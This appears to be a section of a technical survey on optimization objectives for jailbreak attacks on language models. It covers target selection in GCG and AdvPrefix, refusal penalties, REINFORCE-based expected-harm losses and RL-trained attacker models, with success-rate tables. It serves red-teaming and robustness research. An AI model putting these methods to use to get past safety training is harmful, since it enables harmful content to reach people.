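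### Results on models released in 2025

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the broadest retest of the prefilling result. It compared 23 kinds of opening on six large models from 2025, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On average, a generic affirmation succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an affirmation that named the request on 47.1%, and an opening of the form "Here is how to [request]" on 67.3%. The usual GCG target resembles the last two, which suggests that it would fail on roughly a third to a half of requests.

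That is a better result for the affirmative target than Zhu and colleagues obtained, but the tests differ. Struppek and colleagues allowed five variants of each opening and counted a success if any of them worked, so a single attempt at a single opening would succeed less often. They also counted harmful text in a model's reasoning even when the final answer was a refusal.

There is less evidence on 2025 models for GCG itself. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern of fewer refusals without more harmful compliance on Gemma 3 1B, a small 2025 model. Tan and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on only 4.0% of AdvBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 39.9% against Llama 3.2 1B, as judged by GPT-4o. A success rate doesn't show whether the failed attacks never produced the affirmative opening or produced it without a harmful answer after it. Sorting the failures by hand and by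 loss would show this, but the detailed breakdown covers only Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Wan and colleagues published their labels in November 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

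## Can a better choice of target text repair the objective?

Better target text can fix much of what is wrong with the usual objective. Zhu and colleagues kept GCG's search, replaced "Sure, here is" with openings chosen for each model and request, and raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 16.4% to about 70%. Other groups have cut parts of the target, added a penalty for refusals, or picked new targets during the search. Not all of the gains they report come from the target. All of these objectives also still mainly score the start of the answer.

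### How AdvPrefix picks an opening

AdvPrefix, the method of Zhu and colleagues, screens openings for both misspecification and overconstraint before the search begins. It estimates $h$, the chance of harm after an opening, and measures how likely the opening is at the start:

1. An "uncensored" model, usually a chat model that someone has fine-tuned to stop refusing, writes several answers to the request. The attacked model's own probabilities steer the wording, so the text comes out in a style that model finds natural. The first few words of each answer, cut at various lengths, become candidate openings.
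2. Simple rules add variants, such as "Here's" for "Here is", and remove duplicates and refusals.
3. The attacked model continues each candidate 25 times at temperature 1, after a plain handwritten prompt. A judge scores the results, and the average is an estimate $\hat h$ of the chance of harm. A forward pass gives the candidate's loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ with the unoptimised starting suffix.
4. The candidate with the best combined score becomes the target:

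$$\text{score}(y) = 20 \log \hat h(y) - \mathcal{L}_0(y)$$

The two terms usually conflict, because longer openings tend to have a higher $\hat h$ but are initially less likely. In a made-up example, a long opening has $\hat h = 0.8$ and an initial loss of 30, and a short one has $\hat h = 0.3$ and an initial loss of 12. The long one scores higher (−34.5 versus −36.1), although it is initially about 66 million times less likely.

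Giving $h$ a weight of 20 and leaving $p$ to the search makes sense if the search is strong enough, because GCG can raise $p$ by many orders of magnitude but has no direct way to raise $h$. If the attacker had to use the starting prompt as it is, the best opening would be the one with the highest $p \times h$, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on a validation set and then used 20 throughout.

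### Several openings in one loss

An attacker doesn't care whether a harmful answer begins "Here is a guide" or "Here is a comprehensive guide". AdvPrefix can therefore aim at $k$ openings at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(s) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y^{(i)} \mid x, s)$$

If two openings have probabilities 0.02 and 0.03, their separate losses are 3.91 and 3.51. Their combined probability is 0.05, so the combined loss is 3.00, and it can fall to zero if either opening alone becomes certain. Averaging the separate losses would be a poor substitute. The average starts at 3.71 and can never fall below 0.69, because two different openings can't both have a probability above one half.

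The gradient of the combined loss is an average of the separate gradients, weighted by each opening's share of the total probability. Here the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the search favours the opening that is already more likely and can stop optimizing for the other.

No selected opening may be the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum would count some answers twice, since every answer that starts with "Here is a guide" also starts with "Here is". Each opening must also do at least as well under prefilling as a reference opening, which keeps easy but useless alternatives out of the sum. Zhu and colleagues used four openings and packed them into a single forward pass.

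### What the selected openings achieve

The table shows success rates in per cent on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over four runs for GCG. The first three columns of figures are for GCG with a 40-token suffix. In the whole-prompt column, GCG generates the entire 40-token prompt, without appending the request. AutoDAN, a different attack, combines search with guided decoding, here to generate a 200-token prompt. The last two columns compare the usual target with one selected opening.

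| Model | Usual target | One selected opening | Four selected openings | Whole prompt | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 42.1 → 72.6 | 26.3 → 39.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 14.1 → 79.5 | 5.2 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 47.0 → 58.9 | 51.0 → 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 7.4 → 51.2 | 19.7 → 36.0 |

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version reports an increase from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, which matches the whole-prompt result. The 70% figure is the better comparison for ordinary suffix attacks. Most of the benefit comes from choosing a good opening rather than using several. Four openings beat one by 7.5 points on Llama 3.1, but on the other models the difference is at most 2.3 points in either direction.

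The new openings greatly reduced misspecification on every model. With 20-token suffixes and one selected opening, the harmful share of non-refusals rose from 47% to 80% on Llama 2, from 24% to 72% on Llama 3, from 32% to 55% on Llama 3.1 and from 12% to 51% on Gemma 2. Their effect on overconstraint was mixed. Direct refusals fell from 46% to 24% on Llama 3 and from 48% to 18% on Llama 3.1, but barely changed on Llama 2. On Gemma 2 they rose from 4% to 17%, presumably because the better opening was harder to elicit, though the attack still succeeded much more often overall.

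A stronger search also became more useful with a selected target. Doubling the suffix length did little for the usual target on the three newer models, but it added 8 to 15 points with one selected opening.

The same judge helped choose the openings and then scored the attacks, which may have biased the results. Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt results with three other judges, and the gains remained, though some were proportionally smaller. On Llama 3, the attack success rate rose from 27.8% to 82.2% when scored with HarmBench's judge.

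*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, from another group, reports results much less favourable to AdvPrefix. It tested both targets on 100 AdvBench requests with 300 steps of search, where Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000. AdvPrefix averaged 29.0% over four models and ordinary GCG 27.5%, and on Llama 3 AdvPrefix did worse, at 25% against 42%. The two groups scored answers differently, but the shorter search could also explain part of the gap, because it particularly handicaps a method that accepts unlikely openings in exchange for a higher $h$. The gain from a selected opening seems to depend on having enough search to reach it.

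### Asking for less of the target

Another approach keeps an ordinary affirmative opening as the target but no longer requires the model to match all of it. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two unnecessary constraints in the usual loss. The first is on the overall wording, since the loss requires "Here is how to [request]" even though a model that complies might naturally begin "To [request], you". The second is on the last tokens of the target. Llama 3 tends to write "Step 1" in bold and Llama 2 in plain text, so a target with the plain version penalises Llama 3 for its formatting.

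They remove the first demand by putting the desired opening in the prompt, which tells the model how to begin. They remove the second by computing the loss on only the first few target tokens, two in the main Llama 3 attack. Zou and colleagues had rejected a one-token target as too loose, but here the prompt supplies the rest of the opening, which makes the model less likely to change the subject.

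Yang and colleagues searched for universal strings of 100 tokens, placed before the request. They trained on 20 HarmBench requests for 500 steps, tested on the 200 standard requests, and repeated each run three times. The baseline was a version of GCG that already used "Here is" for Llama 3. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The transfer rows are averages over seven other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

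| | Baseline | Shorter loss only | Opening in prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 25.8 | 51.0 | 85.2 |
| Transfer from Llama 3 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| Transfer from Llama 2 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

Shortening the loss alone made the results worse, as one would expect from the objection to very short targets. Most of the gain came from including the opening in the prompt. On Llama 2, including the opening alone did slightly better than making both changes.

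On Llama 3, the extra benefit of the shorter loss is hard to estimate. The runs with only the opening in the prompt had a standard deviation of 25 points. In a separate test of how many tokens to score, the full target reached 71.8% and the two-token version 85.2%, a gap of 13 points, compared with 34 in the table. The shorter loss did seem to make the attack more reliable, since the standard deviation with both changes was only 0.3 points.

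This mainly repairs overconstraint. With the baseline, the target loss on Llama 3 stayed well above the range of 0.04 to 0.24 that Yang and colleagues measured for the model's ordinary answers to benign requests. With both changes, it mostly fell within that range. However, adding the opening to the prompt changes the attack's input as well as its objective. Some of the improvement may come from the model following an instruction about how to answer, which could also help under a different loss. The comparison in the table has no baseline that includes the instruction but leaves the suffix unoptimised.

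The gain in transfer was also uneven. Strings found on Llama 3 succeeded on about 88% of requests to Qwen2 and Vicuna, but on only 13.5% of requests to GPT-4, up from 5.8%.

### Weighting early tokens and penalising refusals

The usual loss weights every target token equally. Zhou and colleagues instead give earlier tokens more weight, following a cosine curve that declines along the target. An invented example shows why this can change the ranking.

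Suppose the target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the first token has a loss of 2.0 and each of the others 0.05, for a total of 2.45. With suffix B, the first token has a loss of 0.3 and each of the others 0.25, for a total of 2.55. GCG selects A because its total is lower. But A gives the first token a probability of only 0.14, so greedy decoding will probably begin with a refusal. With B, every target token has a probability above 0.7, so greedy decoding produces the whole target. Doubling the weight on the first token raises the loss to 4.45 for A and 2.85 for B, so GCG selects B instead.

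The two-token loss of Yang and colleagues is an extreme version of the same idea, with no weight on later tokens. Weighting helps the attack get the model to begin the opening, but doesn't help when the model produces the opening and then fails to follow it up.

To address refusals more directly, Zhou and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

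The refusal term covers a list of phrases such as "sorry, I cannot" and the positions in the response where they might appear. The rationale is that refusals are short and formulaic while harmful answers vary widely, so it is easier to write down what the model should avoid than what it should produce.

To penalise a refusal token, Zhou and colleagues use the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the token's probability. The loss is 2.3 when $q = 0.9$ and 0.01 when $q = 0.01$, so making an already unlikely refusal even less likely barely reduces it. Flipping the sign of the usual loss and minimising $\log q$ would also penalise refusal, but $\log q$ has no lower limit. Cutting $q$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce it by another 4.6, and such reductions could outweigh the affirmative term.

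The penalty addresses one part of misspecification, because it can raise the loss on an answer that agrees and then declines within the scored positions. It doesn't remove overconstraint, because the loss still includes the affirmative target.

The failure counts that Zhu and colleagues collected for the usual target give a rough estimate of how much penalizing refusal phrases could help. If the penalty eliminated every direct refusal, and the answers that replaced them were harmful as often as the existing non-refusals, success with 20-token suffixes would rise from 13% to about 47% on Llama 2, but only from 11% to 12% on Gemma 2. The gain on Gemma 2 is small because most of its answers were off-topic or fictional, and these contain no refusal phrases to penalize.

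A penalty like this also makes phrase matching an especially poor test of success, because the attack directly suppresses the phrases being matched. Zhou and colleagues judge answers with a combination of GPT-4, HarmBench's judge and a model that detects contradictions within the text.

### Taking targets from the model's own answers

AdvPrefix chooses its openings once, before the search has changed the prompt. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* chooses again every few steps. In each round it does the following:

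1. Sample 30 answers to the current prompt at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unusual answers much more common.
2. Discard degenerate text and anything below a threshold for harmfulness. If nothing is left, sample more, up to 100 answers.
3. Rank the rest by harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal.
4. Use the first 20 tokens of the best answer as the target for up to ten updates of the suffix, then start a new round.

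This method addresses both faults. The target is text that the attacked model has just produced, so its wording is less likely to be unnatural for that model. It also comes from an answer that turned out harmful at least once. The method crudely approximates the exact gradient of expected harm by using a single sampled answer in place of the average over all harmful ones. But one harmful continuation is weak evidence of a high $h$, because it could have been luck. AdvPrefix, by comparison, checks each of its openings with 25 continuations.

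*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports an average success rate of 98.8% on four models, with a limit of 30 rounds, or 300 updates. The most relevant baseline, COLD-Attack, averaged 47.0% with a fixed target. COLD-Attack searches over continuous token weights, and the new method uses the same search by default.

The whole difference can't be attributed to the dynamic targets, because the new attack also adjusts the suffix length and the search settings when progress stalls. The attack samples at least 900 answers over 30 rounds, which the equal limit on updates does not count. Despite this sampling, it finished the full test on Llama 3 in 3.7 hours, compared with 16.1 for GCG and 23.2 for AdvPrefix, partly because many requests succeeded in the first few rounds.

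The scoring rule is a more serious problem. It gives harmfulness a weight of 0.4 and each of the other four qualities 0.15, and it counts an answer as a success if the total reaches 0.6. An answer with zero harmfulness and full marks for everything else scores exactly 0.6, so a relevant, fluent and harmless answer could in principle count as a successful attack. The harmfulness threshold in step 2 makes this less likely for the new method, but it applies to the sampled targets, not the final answers. The same five qualities also guide the choice of targets, which favours this attack over baselines that never optimised for them.

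In a larger test, the reported success rate was 100% on each of 40 models. The test set no limit on the number of rounds, so the number used is more informative than the success rate. The average was 1.6 rounds for Llama 3.1 8B and 65 for GPT-OSS-20B.

### What a target text still leaves out

With several openings, each with its own probability $p_i$ and chance of harm $h_i$, the chance of a harmful answer is

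$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i p_i h_i + \Big(1 - \sum_i p_i\Big) g$$

where $g$ is the chance of harm after any other opening. Selection picks openings with a high $h_i$, but from then on the loss depends only on $\sum_i p_i$. The estimates of $h_i$ come from a handwritten prompt, and nothing in the loss keeps them accurate as the search moves away from it. The selected openings for Gemma 2 had the benefit of this screening, and still about half of its non-refusals were not harmful.

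The loss also doesn't reward harmful answers outside the chosen set, which count only towards $g$. Lengthening the target would bring more of the answer into the loss, but it would also increase overconstraint. Choosing targets from the model's own outputs makes this trade-off less severe but doesn't remove it, because the loss still excludes everything after the 20th token.

Developers can also train against particular response openings. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritise training against the kind of answer that the popular affirmative target encourages, and Zhu and colleagues propose using their selected openings as training data. A model trained on those openings might resist them but remain vulnerable to others. Its measured robustness would then depend on whether the evaluator reused the old targets or selected new ones for that model.

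Geisler and colleagues show that the affirmative objective is a special case of maximising expected harm, in which the sampler always returns the target and the judge always scores it 1. AdvPrefix replaces that automatic 1 with an actual judgement, made once before the search. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* repeats the judgement every round, but only to choose the target. Between judgements, both attacks still score a prompt by how likely it makes the target opening.

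## What changes when an attack maximises expected harm as scored by a judge?

At each step, the attack samples some of the model's answers, has a judge score each one, and changes the suffix to make the more harmful answers more likely and the others less likely. It no longer depends on a target text chosen in advance. When Geisler and colleagues gave GCG an objective of this kind and kept the main features of its search, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%.

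### From a judge's score to a gradient

GCG and PGD both need the gradient of their objective with respect to the suffix. This gradient looks difficult to compute for expected harm, because expected harm is a sum over every possible answer and the judge scores finished text. Geisler and colleagues estimate it from scored samples using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992.

Call the expected harm $J(s)$. The judge sees the original request and the answer but not the suffix, so only the probabilities depend on $s$:

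$$\nabla J(s) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x, s)$$

Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, each $\nabla p$ can become $p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum into an average over the answers the model would give:

$$\nabla J(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x, s)\,\big]$$

The attacker can estimate the gradient of expected harm from a few sampled answers. For each answer, the attacker computes the gradient of its log-likelihood with teacher forcing, as for an affirmative target, and multiplies it by the judge's score, so the judge does not need to be differentiable.

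With few samples this estimate is very noisy. Scores are also never negative, so even a feeble answer with a score of 0.1 would pull the suffix towards itself. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from every score. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p] = \sum_y \nabla p = \nabla 1 = 0$. Geisler and colleagues use the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average score of the other samples. With $K$ samples, the weight on sample $i$ is

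$$w_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

and the loss to minimise is $\ell(s) = -\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid x, s)$. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2.

| Score | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 0.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The search tries to make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, the harmless third answer most of all. The weights depend on which other answers are in the sample. If the first answer were missing, the one with a score of 0.2 would have the highest score of the remaining three, and its weight would be +0.15. The search can therefore make a slightly harmful answer more likely early in an attack and less likely later.

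The ordinary affirmative-target loss is a special case of this formula. If $y^\star$ is the only sample, its score is 1 and there is no baseline, the loss becomes $-\log p(y^\star \mid x, s)$.

### What to do when every sample scores zero

If all the scores are equal, the leave-one-out weights are all zero and the search has no direction. This usually happens at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, because every sampled answer is a refusal.

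Geisler and colleagues first adjust the baseline, as if an extra answer with a score of 0.1 always took part in the averages. Four answers that all score 0 then each get a weight of −0.025, and four that all score 1 each get +0.225. So the search moves away from its samples when all are harmless and towards them when all are harmful. But moving away from one refusal may only lead to another, so the attack also needs examples of what to move towards. It uses up to four kinds of sample:

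- The seed is a text that the attacker supplies, by default the affirmative target. It counts as at least 0.5 harmful whatever the judge's score. The model continues it by greedy decoding to 128 tokens, and this guaranteed score does not extend to the continuation.
- The random sample is an answer drawn at a temperature of 0.7.
- The greedy sample is the answer that greedy decoding gives.
- The harmful sample is one the attack has stored from an earlier step. It joins as soon as some answer has scored above 0.2. The attack replaces it when a more harmful one appears, and above a score of 0.75 it prefers longer or more likely answers.

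At the start of a typical attack, the seed might score 0.5 and the greedy and random answers 0. With the adjusted baseline, the seed then gets a weight of about +0.47 and the other two answers about −0.20 each. The resulting objective is close to the affirmative objective plus a refusal penalty like that of Zhou and colleagues, except that the refusals come from the model's current answers instead of a list of phrases.

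The treatment of the seed addresses the case where the model gives the affirmative opening and then turns the request into a joke. The opening keeps its positive score, but the harmless continuation can get a negative weight. In the earlier notation, the attack can now optimise $h$, the chance of harm after the opening, as well as $p$.

The judge, from HarmBench, outputs "yes" or "no" for whether an answer is harmful. If "yes" has probability $a$ and the most likely alternative has probability $b$, the score is $a/(a+b)$. Almost all scores are close to 0 or 1, so an answer that is nearly harmful gets little credit. Geisler and colleagues therefore also score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer in the GCG version. They give early tokens more weight, with the first counting five times as much as the 128th. When two samples begin with the same words, those words get the higher of the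 two scores. Otherwise, an answer that complies for a while and then refuses would push the search away from wording it shares with a fully harmful answer.

One run against Llama 3 shows how the samples work together. At step 7 the random answer happened to be harmful, and the attack stored it as the seed. By step 17 the greedy answer was harmful too, and random answers became more harmful after that. The attack didn't need to make the seed very likely. The seed's loss fell at first, then rose once the greedy answer was harmful, because the search had found another way to make the model comply.

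### How the objective fits into GCG

Because sampling answers separately for every candidate suffix would be far too slow, Geisler and colleagues generate answers once per step, from the current suffix. They then use the likelihood of those answers to score all 512 candidates, which takes only forward passes. Each step generates three answers (one greedy, one random and one that continues the seed), so a run of 500 steps needs about 1,500 generations. A step still takes two to eleven times as long as in ordinary GCG, mainly because the texts to score are longer.

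Expected harm is a consistent objective, given a judge that defines success, but Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss the attack minimises is not strictly consistent. Four hand-picked samples give a biased estimate of the model's responses, and the weights change from step to step, so a lower loss at step 300 than at step 200 does not guarantee a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues choose the final suffix with a modified loss, which adds a penalty of 10 if the greedy answer is harmless and gives that answer double weight if it is harmful.

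The push away from harmless answers has another weakness. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an attack can keep reducing the loss by making a harmless answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues chose a different form for their refusal penalty for this reason. In the example above, making the third answer $e^{10}$ times less likely reduces the loss by 4, as does making the first answer $e^5$ times more likely. The second change is much more useful to the attacker, because the probability taken from one harmless answer may go to another. Drawing fresh samples at the next step reduces this problem, since a new refusal will then get its own negative weight.

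### Results on undefended models

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, with one run per behaviour. HarmBench's main judge scored up to 512 tokens of the greedy answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG, usual target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, usual target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
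| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

All ten comparisons favour the new objective, most by a large margin. The exception is PGD on Llama 2, where a rise from 17% to 22% on 200 behaviours is small enough to be chance. GCG gained 24 points on the same model, so the objective can work there. PGD was already weak on Llama 2 with the usual target, and its search may reach too few harmful answers for the judge's scores to guide it, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

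The GCG attacks optimised the same judge that later decided whether they had succeeded, which could inflate their scores. The PGD attacks offer a partial check because they used a different judge during the search, HarmBench's smaller one based on Mistral 7B. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with 128-token answers, REINFORCE-PGD's success rate was 96% under the judge it had optimised but 70% under the main judge. The rate for the usual target fell only from 66% to 58%. Some of REINFORCE's apparent gain was therefore specific to the judge it had optimised, although a clear advantage remained. On Llama 3, the usual target did better under the main judge at 128 tokens, by 55% to 48%, and REINFORCE came out ahead only at 512.

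A well-chosen fixed target does nearly as well on Llama 3. Geisler and colleagues generated AdvPrefix openings for the model and ran ordinary GCG on them, which succeeded on 70% of behaviours. REINFORCE with the usual affirmative seed reached 73%, and REINFORCE with an AdvPrefix opening as its seed reached 81%. So the two improvements partly overlap, and judging answers throughout the search added 11 points to a good opening. (The gap between the methods was far wider on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers.)

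### Which samples matter

An ablation on Llama 3 added the samples one after another. Again, the figures are success rates in per cent.

| Samples in the objective | First 128 tokens judged | 512 tokens judged |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative seed only (ordinary GCG) | 29 | 35 |
| Random answer added | 22 | 36 |
| Seed continued to 128 tokens | 24 | 34 |
| Stored harmful answer added | 42 | 56 |
| Greedy answer added | 66 | 73 |

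The random answer, the only one of the four drawn by ordinary sampling, did not help by itself, and continuing the seed made little difference. The success rate rose only when the attack could keep a harmful answer it had found and make it more likely, and rose again with the greedy answer. Geisler and colleagues ran their ablations on 50 behaviours, but the table's first and last rows match the results on all 200, so the table probably mixes the two. Either way, differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful.

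The benefit from the greedy answer needs careful interpretation because the benchmark judges that same answer. Once the greedy answer is harmful, the GCG version also rejects any new suffix that would make the answer harmless. An attack meant to maximise expected harm over all sampled answers might not need either feature. Geisler and colleagues say they avoided design choices that help only under greedy evaluation. They also report that using more random samples had little effect once they accounted for the extra computation.

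### Is this still a target objective?

The usual way to describe these attacks is that one kind makes a chosen text likely and the other kind shapes the whole distribution of answers. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, from October 2026, shows that the two descriptions can refer to the same search direction. The proof takes the REINFORCE gradient and divides it by $J(s)$:

$$\nabla \log J(s) = \frac{\nabla J(s)}{J(s)} = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x,s)\, r(x,y)}{J(s)}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x, s)$$

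The fraction is the harm-weighted distribution $\pi$ introduced earlier, so the right-hand side is the average likelihood gradient over targets drawn from $\pi$. The theorem requires some chance of a harmful answer, so that $J(s)$ is not zero. It also treats the suffix as continuous, as GCG does when it computes gradients.

Dividing each of the four example scores by their total, 1.2, gives an estimate of $\pi$ with weights of 0.75, 0.08, 0 and 0.17. None of these is negative, whereas REINFORCE's baseline makes three of its four weights negative. The baseline cancels out on average, so both estimates would point the same way with many independent samples from the model, but they can differ a lot with only four.

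The equivalence holds at a fixed suffix. After the suffix changes, $\pi$ changes too, and the old targets no longer match it exactly. GCG also swaps whole tokens, to which a statement about gradients need not apply. However, a related result does cover changes of any size. Let $\pi_0$ be the harm-weighted distribution at the current suffix $s_0$. If the two suffixes can produce the same answers, $J(s)/J(s_0)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x,s)/p(y \mid x,s_0)$ over $\pi_0$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

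$$\log \frac{J(s)}{J(s_0)} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x, s_0)\big]$$

If a new suffix raises the average log-likelihood of targets drawn from $\pi_0$, it must also raise expected harm, but a suffix can raise expected harm while lowering that average. Suppose the only two harmful answers each have a probability of 0.01, and a swap changes these to 0.03 and 0.001. Expected harm rises from 0.020 to 0.031, but the average log-likelihood falls by 0.6 because one of the targets has become ten times less likely. A search that scored candidates by the average log-likelihood of these targets would therefore reject the swap.

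Whether it is a mistake to make a text likely therefore depends on where the text comes from and whether the attack updates it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* regularly renews its targets, so they are closer to draws from the current $\pi$ than AdvPrefix's fixed openings are. The paper classifies attacks as static or dynamic according to whether they fix the target, suffix length and search settings in advance, and treats this as separate from whether the loss is a likelihood or a reward.

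The theorem does not make the targets easier to find, because drawing from $\pi$ is difficult when harmful answers are rare. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* acknowledges this and constructs substitute targets from the model's outputs, in a method built for AI agents. Geisler and colleagues' seed and stored harmful answer also serve as substitutes. The seed is a guess at a draw from $\pi$, and the stored answer is a real draw obtained with an earlier suffix. This may be why the stored answer helped so much in the ablation and a single random answer did not.

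### Training an attacker model on a judge's scores

Other groups use a judge's scores to train a second language model that writes attack prompts, usually in readable text. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) states the standard objective. Write $a_\theta(u \mid x)$ for the probability that an attacker model with parameters $\theta$ responds to request $x$ with prompt $u$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; u \sim a_\theta}[\,r\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(a_\theta \,\|\, a_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

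where $r$ is the score of the answer that the target model gives to $u$. The second term penalises the attacker for drifting away from its original version $a_{\text{ref}}$, which helps to keep its prompts fluent.

The log-derivative identity applies here too, but it now gives $\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log a_\theta(u \mid x)]$, where the probabilities come from the attacker model, not the target. An experimenter can therefore train against a commercial system without access to its weights, and the trained attacker can write prompts for new requests without another search. However, the update has much less information, because the attacker model gets one score for a whole prompt, while GCG's gradient shows how each suffix token affects the likelihood of an answer.

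Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system. In each round it wrote twelve attacks for each of four goals. The training compared the attacks for a goal with one another, using the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that goal's scores. Suppose four attacks had scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2. Their weights would be about +1.32, −0.44, −0.66 and −0.22, in the same proportions as the leave-one-out weights. The sparse-reward problem returns as well, and Liu and colleagues drop any group whose scores are practically identical. To keep such groups rare, they use graded scores that separate partial engagement from a clear refusal. Where a filter screens prompts before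 the model sees them, an attack can also earn something for getting past the filter.

A graded reward can give credit for qualities other than harm. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance $a$, harmful content $c$ and detail $d$, and sets the reward to $a(c+d)/200$. Multiplying by relevance gives off-topic answers no reward, but a relevant, detailed and harmless answer can score $10 \times (0+10)/200 = 0.5$, half of the maximum. This could help early in training, when any engagement is progress, but the attack could also converge on prompts that elicit only such answers. A separate score for the prompt penalises attacks that abandon the original objective.

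Judges can also be wrong about what happened. Liu and colleagues reviewed a set of cases in which their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, gave credit for violations of the intended policy that had not occurred. They do not show that the attacker learned to exploit these errors. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a strong judge. A large model writes a scoring rubric for each goal, and a small model or the target model applies it.

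### Does a graded reward work better than a binary one?

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward designs under otherwise similar conditions. The attacker was a small network, rather than a language model, that chose among five ways to rewrite a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper model did the writing. The researchers consider judges unreliable on adversarial text, so their reward measured how similar in meaning an answer was to a reference answer from Vicuna. The graded version used the average similarity, from 0 to 1, and the binary version gave 1 if the similarity was above 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

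An answer counted as successful if its similarity was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal words. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the unmodified requests as a baseline.

| Model | Unmodified request | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
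| Tiny Aya | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues say graded rewards are one of the main reasons for attack success, but their results only partly support this. The graded reward was about 4 points better on the two Llama models, with overlapping confidence intervals, and 10 to 17 points worse on the other two. It did better in every test where separate safety filters surrounded the model. An extra bonus for reaching a similarity threshold did not help.

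Their explanation is that a binary reward fails on models that refuse often, because the attacker rarely sees a success, while a graded reward misleads the attacker on easier models if similarity is a poor guide to success. The results with safety filters fit this explanation. The success rates on unmodified requests fit less well, because Qwen3's was lower than the larger Llama model's, though both figures have wide uncertainty.

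These results are only limited evidence about judge scores, because similarity to a reference answer is also a kind of target objective. It does not require exact wording, but an equally harmful answer with different content can still score poorly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that some of the reference answers may even be refusals. The general trade-off probably applies to judge scores too. A graded score provides a signal before the first success, but it risks leading the search towards answers that score well without being successes.

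### Sending gradients through the judge

REINFORCE uses the judge's score but not its gradient. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) had already tried using both. Generation normally blocks gradients because picking a token is a discrete choice. The paper replaced each choice with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a weighted mixture of tokens that usually puts most of its weight on one. The model takes each mixture as input and produces the next, and a safety classifier scores the resulting sequence of mixtures. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient of the classifier's score flows back through that sequence to the prompt.

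In principle this provides more information than REINFORCE, since the gradient indicates which changes would make the answer look more harmful and how the prompt could produce them. It also requires much more. The attacker needs the weights of both the judge and the model, and the judge must be able to read mixtures of the model's tokens. In these experiments both were versions of LaMDA, a Google model, with two billion parameters. The gradient also has to pass through every generated token. Wichers and colleagues trained with six-token prompts and four-token answers, whereas Geisler and colleagues could use 128-token answers.

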